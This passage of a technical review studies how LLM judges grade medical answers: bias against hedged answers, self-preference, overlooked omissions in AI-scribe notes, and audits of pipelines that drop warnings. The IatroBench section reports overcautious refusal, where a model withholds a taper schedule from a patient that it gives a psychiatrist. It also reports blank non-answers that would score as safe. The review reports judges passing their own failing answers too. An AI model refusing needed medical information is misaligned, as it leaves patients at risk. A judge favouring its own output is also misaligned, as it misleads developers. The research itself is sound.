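In one of their examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by saying that, as a language model, it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human rater preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its own answer. A judge that favours familiar text may reward a stock disclaimer even when it serves no purpose.

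Later work suggests perplexity is a smaller part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges often favoured English, and the bias remained among comparisons with the same difference in perplexity. A correct warning in Bengali or Swahili could therefore lose to a worse answer in English even with a correction for perplexity.

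Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. For each judge, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

where 1 means no self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, and both Llama 4 models were harder on their own answers than on other models' answers.

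Self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals. When the judge had written the answer, the odds of wrongly passing it on these criteria were about twice what the other factors predicted. Criteria about hedging showed no clear effect. So the danger for referrals may be that a judge passes its own answers when they fail to send someone to hospital, rather than that it penalises the words "see a doctor".

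Perplexity didn't explain these ratios well. On HealthBench, the ratios were lower for answers with higher perplexity under the judge, which is consistent with likelihood bias. On a test of following instructions, the ratio instead rose from 0.94 for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity to 1.51 for the quarter with the highest, though the second figure was very uncertain. Pombal and colleagues found that the ratios were more closely linked to answer length and to whether the judge could recognise its own writing.

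### Two studies of hedged answers

As with reward models, a grader may penalise hedges without favouring likely text. The two studies below tested hedging directly, but neither measured how probable the answers were.

EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), contains 2,000 factual answers and 823 pairs of responses to instructions. The researchers used GPT-4o to add expressions of doubt or certainty that are common in models' writing, and people checked that the results sounded natural. The judge model had to say whether each factual answer was correct, given a reference answer, and choose the correct response in each pair.

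The table shows how often each judge was right. The columns for single answers cover correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Single, plain | Single, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
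| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedging lowered the grades of correct answers in nine of the ten comparisons. Expressions of certainty such as "I am confident that" also tended to lower grades, but by less. Human raters who judged a sample of 100 answers were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to extend this result to other languages. Their pilot seemed to confirm it. GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of correct plain answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. However, the pilot had 20 answers of each kind, so the gap was seven answers. When the researchers read the errors, they also found that some of the hedged templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi.

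The researchers rewrote the templates and built a larger test from 320 factual questions. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, each written in a plain and a hedged version in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), for a total of 5,120 items. With the repaired templates, GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of correct plain answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

A strong preference remained when the judge compared two answers. It could choose either answer or declare a tie.

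| Pair | Chose plain | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never favoured confident wording over factual accuracy. But when both answers were correct, it chose the plain one 99.7% of the time, even though it could declare a tie. It readily declared ties between two wrong answers, so it wasn't ignoring that option. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the judge rates plain answers higher because they look more like the short reference answer.

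The wording of the hedges probably accounts for much of the disagreement about single answers. Datta and Baitalik used simple phrases such as "I think" and "probably", while EMBER includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably take for a failure to answer. The effect on GPT-4o's results also varied with the text being judged. Hedging lowered them by 19 percentage points for correct answers from GPT-4, but by only 6.6 points for those from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

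The difficulty of the questions may matter too. GPT-4o-mini made almost no mistakes on Datta and Baitalik's short facts, so a hedge had little chance of changing the verdict. EMBER's judges rejected 5% to 17% of GPT-4's correct answers even without a hedge, so more of EMBER's cases were borderline.

EMBER is still good evidence that ordinary hedges can mislead some judges, but it doesn't establish a penalty for hedging in general. The preference in pairwise comparisons is better supported because both studies found it, although Datta and Baitalik used only one judge and no human raters. All of these judges are also old by late-2026 standards.

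### A hedged right answer and a confident wrong one

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers for a patient with arthritis:

> I'm not completely sure, but for arthritis people normally take methotrexate once a week. A weekly dose may be 15 mg.

> For arthritis, take 15 mg of methotrexate once a day.

The hedged answer is correct, and the confident one could kill the patient. Suppose the judge marks out of 10 and takes off 3 points for the hedge. It takes off only 2 for the wrong schedule, because the drug, the disease and the number of milligrams are all right. The safe answer gets 7 and the dangerous one gets 8. (The marks are invented.)

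How often this would happen depends on the judge and the question. GPT-4o-mini made the equivalent mistake in 2 of 1,280 pairs in the multilingual test. In EMBER, GPT-4o chose the wrong response in 6.7% of pairs when both were plain and in 11.7% when only the correct one was hedged.

A preference for unhedged wording can also do harm when every answer is correct. If the patient hasn't said why they take methotrexate, "Probably once a week, but some cancer treatments use daily doses" is a better answer than "once a week". Yet a judge with "once a week" as its reference may mark both correct and then choose the shorter one. A system that uses this judge to pick the best of several answers could lose many of these hedges, much as ranking by probability removes warnings with varied wording.

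The same preference can change which model looks better. In EMBER, Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on that comparison would choose the weaker model, and a model trained on such grades would learn to sound sure. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so training with them would have the same effect.

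### Grading correctness and confidence separately

The most useful change is to ask the grader for two grades, one for whether the answer is correct and another for whether its confidence fits the evidence. In the methotrexate example, the hedged answer would pass on correctness but score slightly lower on confidence, since the weekly schedule for arthritis is well established. The confident answer would fail on correctness, and the developer could rule it out before looking at style.

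The grades for correctness and confidence should come from separate requests. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade several qualities in one response, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Similarly, a low confidence grade could lower a correctness grade that comes after it in the same response.

Separate criteria help only if the judge applies them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the answers unchanged, so the verdict should always have flipped. It flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand. Some may still have been faulty, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the failures.

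Matched versions show whether a judge confuses confidence with correctness. The developer writes each test answer four ways and changes nothing else:

| Version | Example of a judge's score |
|---|---|
| Right, plain | 9 |
| Right, hedged | 6 |
| Wrong, hedged | 3 |
| Wrong, plain | 7 |

Here hedging lowers the score by 3 points when the answer is right and 4 when it is wrong. This judge fails because a plain wrong answer outscores a hedged right one. Speakers of the language should read the hedged versions first, since bad templates caused most of the penalty in the multilingual pilot. The test should also include paraphrases that keep the meaning, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does, to check whether any change of wording affects the judge's score.

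An average can hide changes in individual verdicts. When EMBER added hedges to both responses in a pair, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but 22.1% of its verdicts changed. Slightly more went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Developers should count the changes in each direction.

Grading answers one at a time avoids some of the preference for plain wording, but it has a drawback. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) found that judges sometimes pointed out an inserted error when explaining their score but did not lower the score. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which tested judges that can also read images, this was more common when they scored single answers than when they compared two. When comparing, however, judges often picked a winner between two equally good answers. A reasonable compromise is to check the facts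 in each answer separately, then compare only the answers that pass, allowing ties.

Calibration against human grades can correct the remaining bias. Suppose a judge scores plain answers an average of 0.2 points lower than doctors do, and hedged answers 1.2 points lower. Hedging then accounts for about 1 point of the 1.2-point gap. The developer can add that point back to hedged answers, or put the cases with the largest errors in the judge's prompt with the doctors' grades, as Ohi and colleagues did to reduce likelihood bias. Adding a fixed point is risky if the judge penalises justified and needless hedges differently, so the calibration set needs both kinds.

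The human graders need to know which doubts are justified. EMBER's raters had a reference answer for each question, but whether a medical hedge is justified often depends on facts that the patient left out. Using several automatic judges is a weaker substitute for human grades. It reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests, but a majority vote can't remove a bias against hedging that most of the judges share.

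## Automatic graders that overlook missing information

An automatic grader can detect a missing warning only if it has information about what the answer should have contained. A judge can mark down a hedge because the hedge is in the answer, but an omitted warning leaves no text to grade. A developer can look up the log-probability of an unlikely warning and exempt it from a cutoff. This doesn't work for a missing warning, which has no log-probability, and leaving the warning out can even raise a summed score.

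### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document alongside a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. A simple program could do this task perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2, where 100 means listing every missing line and nothing else.

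Three of the models also had to find added lines taken from Harry Potter. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Their scores for finding deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. Each token has a "key", a set of numbers used to calculate how much weight the token gets. A deleted line, unlike an added one, has no keys. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation, but the marker also gives the location of each gap, which would help whatever the cause.

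Models were worse at identifying missing lines when fewer were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. That is discouraging for grading medical answers, which may lack only one warning.

Newer models have largely solved the easier parts of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but 23.4 or 44.7 on code changes, depending on how the test was programmed. The models always had the original to compare with, but a grader of medical answers usually has no complete answer to use this way.

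### Building notes with one fact missing

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges that had no complete version to consult. They studied AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three earlier audits they cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. An LLM judge often checks these notes by reading them alongside the transcript.

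Testing such a judge requires notes that are known to lack a particular fact. The researchers built them in four steps:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list. For consultations where people had already written such lists, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts.
2. A model corrected the existing note against the transcript and the list. All 98 of the published clinicians' notes that the researchers audited had at least one material discrepancy with their own transcripts.
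3. A model made a copy of the corrected note with one fact removed, added or altered.
4. Models from different families checked the change. They rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

This produced 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact. Most of the results below use 495 of them, including 293 omissions, along with 112 corrected notes.

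The researchers also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Without written definitions, two models gave the same grade 66% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The researchers then wrote a rubric that asks these questions in order:

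1. Would a competent doctor plausibly act differently if the error stood? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, such as an unrecorded allergy? If so, the fact is critical.
3. Does the error materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
4. Otherwise, the fact is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one. With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. The rubric may not explain the whole increase, because the second comparison used a different pair of models and more items. In a related study, a clinician from outside the team applied the rubric to 12 findings, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

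Consistent grades can still be too severe. One model family graded 64% of a set of items as critical with the rubric and 51% without it.

### Comparing a pair and flagging a single note

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. Paired discrimination measures how often a judge scores the flawed note below its corrected twin, with ties counting as half:

$$D = P(\text{flawed} < \text{corrected}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

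A judge that guesses scores 0.5. In practice, a judge sees a single note without a corrected version to compare it with, so the measures that matter are the detection rate (the share of notes with an omission that it flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of corrected notes that it flags).

The researchers tested eight judge designs. They differed in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the best design gave both notes the same score in 41% of omission pairs.

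When given single notes, the same design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of corrected notes, a difference that could easily be noise. A yes-or-no design detected 42.3% of the omissions but also flagged 32.1% of the corrected notes.

All eight designs used the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first. When the researchers ran two of the designs with a Gemini model, paired discrimination was still much lower for omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than for added or altered facts (0.95 and 0.96). But one of the two designs detected about 20% of omissions with 1% to 4% false alarms, so the failure on single notes depends partly on the model.

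People may not have the same weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors.

### Remedies that failed

Changing the wording of the prompt did little. One judge, which the researchers' company uses in its product, had a prompt that included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered paired discrimination from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556 and increased detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

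Voting didn't help much either. Running the judge eight times and combining the results raised paired discrimination by an average of 0.036.

The researchers also used a program called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In one search, the winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones. In another, the winning prompt scored 0.4 points higher on new consultations, far less than the usual variation between runs.

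The test settings handicapped these searches, but the researchers recognised this only later. The winning instructions from an earlier search were to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, but the settings did not allow the judge to do this.

### Checking one fact at a time

Listing the facts and then checking them turned out to be the most useful change. Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

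1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest with the severity rubric.
3. The judge checks each fact against the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second version uses the prompt from the earlier search but lets the judge reason before scoring. In a single response, the judge lists and checks the facts, then scores the note from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it three times per note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

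| Judge | Pairs with added or altered facts | Pairs with omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Among omissions of critical facts, the pipeline detected 39.7% and the single prompt detected 58.9%. The pipeline identified the missing fact and cost about 45 cents a note, while the single prompt returned only a score but cost about 5 cents. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they are based on only three and seven of the 112 corrected notes.

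The final step of the pipeline matters because averaging the verdicts would dilute a missing fact, much as perplexity dilutes a wrong word. Corrected notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a subset of the notes, flagging those whose share of listed facts fell below a cutoff detected 7.6% of omissions with a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate.

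The list accounts for only part of the pipeline's gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that checked each fact separately reached 0.786.

It is less clear why the single prompt works. An ordinary prompt that asked about completeness did equally well on pairs when given the same room to reason (0.670 against 0.669). The researchers didn't test whether the ordinary prompt could also flag single notes reliably.

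Both versions failed when the main statement of a fact was missing but the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's reasoning. Not flagging such a note is arguably right, since it does contain the fact, but a colleague who reads only the examination section would miss the finding.

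The thresholds also didn't transfer to 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline detected 51.7% of notes with a verified omission but also flagged 22.4% of those that an earlier check had cleared. The single prompt detected 85.1% of the notes with omissions and flagged 44.2% of the cleared ones. Some of the cleared notes may have had real omissions, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

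Lead author Sebastian Fox works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the study took place there. He designed the pipeline's tests and was also the physician who checked its verdicts. The pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed on ten notes, and he sided with the pipeline every time, without knowing which verdict was which. The team released the benchmark, prompts and judgements, so others can repeat most of the work. Another concern is that the pipeline resembles the method used to build the test. However, a cruder fact-checking method with different prompts did about as well on pairs, which suggests the gain doesn't depend on that resemblance.

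### Disagreement with clinicians about what is missing

A chatbot's answer usually has no source like a scribe's transcript to supply the list of facts it should include. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. It used three models, three types of rubric and two datasets with clinicians' assessments.

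The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a random incomplete answer as worse than a random complete one, so random guessing would score 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved almost no work.

When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often disagreed about what was missing. They cited the same omission in 24.6% of cases, overlapping ones in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited the lack of a list of symptoms that mean it is time to stop. A system that rewrote the answer to fix the omission the judge cited would have left out the clinician's warning.

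Adding worked examples to the prompt made most judges flag more answers but didn't reliably help them distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones. With one rubric, AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

Checklists didn't help when a model had to write them. On the dataset without clinicians' checklists, judges that used model-written ones had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51. On the other dataset, judges that used clinicians' checklists reached 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result because a model had used the same checklists to produce the verdicts treated as correct. The result shows that models can agree on how to apply a checklist, but not that they can identify the information a clinician would notice is missing.

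GPT-5 Mini was the strongest judge in this study, and a model also classified the reasons for each verdict. Stronger judges may do better, but deciding what belongs on the list would still be a problem.

### When caution withholds information

Sometimes information is missing because the model declined to provide it. Gringras (2026) wrote 60 medical scenarios for *IatroBench* and collected answers from six models. In 54 of the scenarios, a cautious refusal would leave the person at risk. Each answer received a score from 0 to 3 for harmful statements and another from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions.

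In one scenario, a patient has taken 6 mg of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine, every day for three years. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and ten days of pills remain. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely.

In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule. It did warn against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist treating such a patient, the model gave a schedule all five times. The average omission score was 2.0 for the patient and 0.2 for the psychiatrist. The model could evidently produce the information, but some of its caution was reasonable because no guideline endorses a ten-day schedule.

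Gringras wrote 22 such pairs. Across five models, the omission score was 0.38 points higher for patients when Opus did the scoring and 0.22 points higher when Gemini 3 Flash did. For Opus's own answers, the gap was 0.65 points when Opus scored them but only 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash did. The paired questions also differed in wording and clinical detail, so the gap can't be attributed to the person's identity alone.

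A more specific check supports the idea that caution plays a part. Gringras listed the actions that a good answer should include and marked those likely to trigger a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule. In the pairs with detailed grading, answers to patients scored 68.9% on the marked actions, and answers to doctors scored 82.0%. On the other actions, the scores were nearly equal (71.2% and 72.9%).

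Opus checked each answer against the list of actions, while Gemini used a simpler rubric. Gemini gave a score of zero to 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers in which Opus found some omission harm. It gave zero to all ten alprazolam answers, with or without a schedule.

Gringras attributes this mainly to the rubric. If an answer offers one practical way forward, the rubric limits its omission score to 1, so a refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department does well. Two physicians who used the rubric agreed with Gemini about as closely as they agreed with each other. The choice of model seems to matter too, because Opus scored omissions higher than Gemini did even when both used the same rubric.

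Scoring only harmful statements would hide omissions completely. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 questions from doctors, for reasons the study couldn't establish. A blank answer contains no harmful statements, so it would get a perfect safety score.

Penalising every refusal would also be wrong. The other six scenarios are controls where caution is correct, such as a request for an exact insulin dose without the information needed to calculate it. The refusal in the methotrexate answer is similar, because the patient hasn't supplied what a doctor would need to set the dose.

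### Whether likelihood is the cause

None of these studies measured how probable the missing text was, so they don't show that judges overlook missing warnings because the warnings are unlikely. The attention explanation applies equally to standard and unusual warnings, since a missing warning of either kind leaves no text to attend to. The rubric in IatroBench is another cause unrelated to likelihood.

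A direct test would remove equally severe facts from the same notes, half of them easy to predict from the remaining text and half surprising. Judges might overlook missing facts more often when the facts are predictable, because the rest of the note already suggests them. The usual worry about likelihood-based scores is the opposite, that they miss surprising facts.

Likelihood can still cause omissions that a judge then overlooks. Suppose ranking by probability removes a needed warning from 10% of answers, and a judge catches 24.6% of these omissions, as the pipeline did with clinical notes. About 7.5% of all answers would reach patients without the warning.

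### A fact list for the methotrexate answer

Suppose a chatbot gives this shorter version of the methotrexate answer:

> For arthritis, you take methotrexate once a week. A weekly dose may be 15 mg. I can't tell you what your own dose should be, but the doctor who prescribed it can.

An automatic grader that looks only for errors would pass an answer whose statements are all true, even if the answer omits a required fact. To check for omissions, a developer lists the required facts from a medicine regulator's guidance, without looking at the answer, and rates each one with the severity rubric.

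| Required fact | Grade | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| For arthritis, take it once a week | Critical | Yes |
| Do not take it daily | Critical | No |
| Taking it more often can be fatal | Critical | No |
| Ask the prescriber about your own dose | Critical | Yes |
| Some cancer treatments use other schedules | Supporting | No |

The answer fails because it omits two critical facts. Omitting the fact about cancer wouldn't be enough on its own to fail it, since this patient has arthritis. The list doesn't include the patient's own dose, so refusing to give it doesn't count against the answer.

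Now suppose the chatbot adds "Taking it more often can kill you" but leaves out "never daily". The judge might mark both missing facts as present, because daily is more often than weekly. This resembles the repeated facts that both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed on. A stricter entry, such as "the sentence with the schedule also says not to take it daily", would catch the omission.

The list can't catch a dangerous addition. The answer could include every required fact and also say "take an extra tablet if your joints flare up". The pipeline had the same weakness, scoring only 0.661 on pairs with added or altered facts. A separate judge should therefore check for false statements.

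The list itself may be incomplete, especially if a model writes it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were better at judging whether a word fitted the rule than at writing out all the words that did. The largest model in one family had an F1 score of 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, where 1 is perfect. Reasoning before answering almost closed this gap for GPT-5.1, but no rule this simple defines which warnings a patient needs.

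Reviewing the list afterwards is a weak safeguard. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys, models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. It seems safer to have two pharmacists write separate lists from the guidance and then combine the lists, because one may include a warning that the other misses. They would need to do this once for each drug and disease, and again only when the guidance changes.

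## Testing a pipeline and weighting errors by harm

A list of required facts, like the one for methotrexate, can test a single answer or a whole pipeline. Average quality isn't enough to judge a pipeline, because it can improve while the results for some requests get much worse. In *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) deleted part of a model's KV cache (its stored attention states). On one code-completion task, this raised the average score from 71.0 with the full cache to 75.2 out of 100, but 3% of requests lost more than ten points.

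### An audit in five steps

1. List the critical content from a source that doesn't depend on the model's likelihood, such as a regulator's guidance or incident reports. Grade each item with a severity rubric.
2. Take a text that contains the item and make three matched versions: one without it, one that alters it ("daily" for "weekly") and one that rewords it without changing the meaning.
3. Add a control, which is a harmless edit with the same number of tokens and about the same total surprisal.
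4. Run every version through the pipeline and record whether the item survives each stage.
5. Report survival for each grade of severity, next to average quality.

The list has to come from outside the model, because a search among the surprising words would overlook a predictable "not".

The warning "Never take it every day" could be paired with the control "The carton is now pale green" if the scoring model gives them similar surprisal. If a stage drops both equally often, it is probably dropping unusual text in general, but if it drops the warning more often, there is probably another cause, such as a grader that gives warnings low scores. Controls work best for testing one stage at a time, because a good answer about dosing wouldn't mention the carton. To test a ranking step, the developer can insert the control into finished answers.

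Suppose that 1,000 test questions each come with a leaflet that bans daily use (the counts are invented).

| Point in the pipeline | Runs that still include the ban | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original leaflet | 1,000 | |
| Compressed leaflet | 900 | 90% |
| At least one of eight draft answers | 882 | 98% |
| Answer ranked first by likelihood | 441 | 50% |

Perfect compression would raise the final count only to 490, while a ranking step that always kept the ban would raise it to 882. A model may also use its training to restore a ban that the compressor deleted, so the developer should record recoveries as well as losses.

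The report should have a separate column for severity. If the list has 20 critical items and 980 minor ones, and the pipeline loses ten of each, it keeps 98% of all items but only half of the critical ones.

### Separating rarity from meaning

A warning may disappear because its words are rare or because it is a warning. To tell which, the developer can write both the warning and the harmless sentence in common and in rare words. Suppose a ranking step keeps them at these rates:

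| | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 94% | 70% |
| Harmless sentence | 95% | 72% |

Here rare wording lowers survival by about 24 percentage points whatever the sentence means, so rewriting the warning in common words should help. Rewriting wouldn't help much if the warning survived only 70% of the time in either wording while the harmless sentence survived 95% of the time.

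In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) applied a similar design to grammar. They started from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of sentence pair in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. For each type they generated 1,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, 1,000 with rare ones and 1,000 with very rare ones, which occur at most about once in six million words. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher summed log-probability.

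In seven base models, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 between the most common and the rarest words. With natural logarithms, that multiplies the perplexity per word by about 13. Yet accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and very rare sets. A perplexity cutoff could therefore discard a leaflet because of its rare drug names, even if the model correctly prefers "weekly" to "daily" when comparing two versions of the instruction.

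Accuracy fell much further when the task required information about a particular word. For example, "were readjusted" is grammatical and "were flounced" isn't, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. On one set of such pairs, average accuracy fell by 14.1 points. A rare drug with an unusual schedule may pose a similar problem, because the model needs information about that drug and not just about dosing instructions in general.

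Some of the rare pairs were also hard for people. On the types where the models' accuracy declined, three English speakers answered "cannot decide" for 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words. When White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' accuracy fell by 4.2 points instead of 6.7. An audit of warnings needs the same kind of check, or it may count a confusing rewording as a failure of the pipeline.

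The chat version of Gemma 4 31B was right on 58.9% of sentence pairs when the researchers used log-probability, but on 88.3% when they used its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether each sentence was grammatical. A chat model's log-probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to what it can recognise, although none of the pairs tested warnings or doses.

### Checking which words changed the score

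Even when two versions of a text differ by one critical word, that word's own probability may not account for the difference in their perplexity, because the word also changes the context for everything after it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of the difference comes from the word itself.

They put both sentences of a pair into one prompt, with a label for each, and then make a second prompt that swaps the sentences. For methotrexate, one prompt could label "take it weekly" as safe for arthritis and "take it daily" as dangerous, and the other would reverse them. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the perplexities of the same token in the two prompts, and $K$ is the set of key tokens (here "weekly" and "daily"), then

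$$\text{plain proportion} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} |a_i - b_i|}{\sum_i |a_i - b_i|}$$

The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability. Suppose the absolute differences are 3 for "weekly", 5 for "daily", 4 for the full stops and 4 for everything else. The two key words then account for 8/16, or half, of the total.

This proportion does not depend on whether the differences favour the right prompt. A normalised version keeps the sign of each token's share, averages the shares of the key tokens and subtracts the median share of all tokens. In the example, if both key words favour the right prompt, their shares are 3/16 and 5/16, which average 0.25. With a median of 0.01, the result is 0.24.

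The researchers tested four open base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On two grammar tasks, the key words reached at most about 0.5 on the normalised measure. Full stops explained part of the rest, perhaps because the model predicted that the sentence would continue. Even when accuracy on a task was high, the key words didn't necessarily explain most of the difference.

The formula may account for part of that ceiling. The average share of two key tokens can't exceed one half, even if together they explain the whole difference. The plain proportion doesn't have this limit, so an audit should report both.

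Perplexity also gives very unlikely tokens a large influence. Halving a probability from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 2 to a token's perplexity, but halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 adds 100. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity to capture such spikes. For a pipeline that ranks by log-probability, signed differences in surprisal seem more useful because they add up to the difference in the score it uses. If most of that difference comes from words after "never", giving "never" a better score won't stop the pipeline from ranking the warning too low.

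### How many trials a safety claim needs

If a pipeline loses a warning at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no losses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no losses, the upper bound on the loss rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a loss, and each loss that occurs raises the number of trials needed.

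| Losses seen | Bound after 300 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 77,500 |

The bound applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If the 300 trials are split equally among ten drugs, each drug has only 30 trials, and with no losses in those 30, the upper bound on that drug's loss rate is 9.5%. Running the same ten leaflets 30 times each gives even weaker evidence about other leaflets, because losses may depend on a leaflet's wording.

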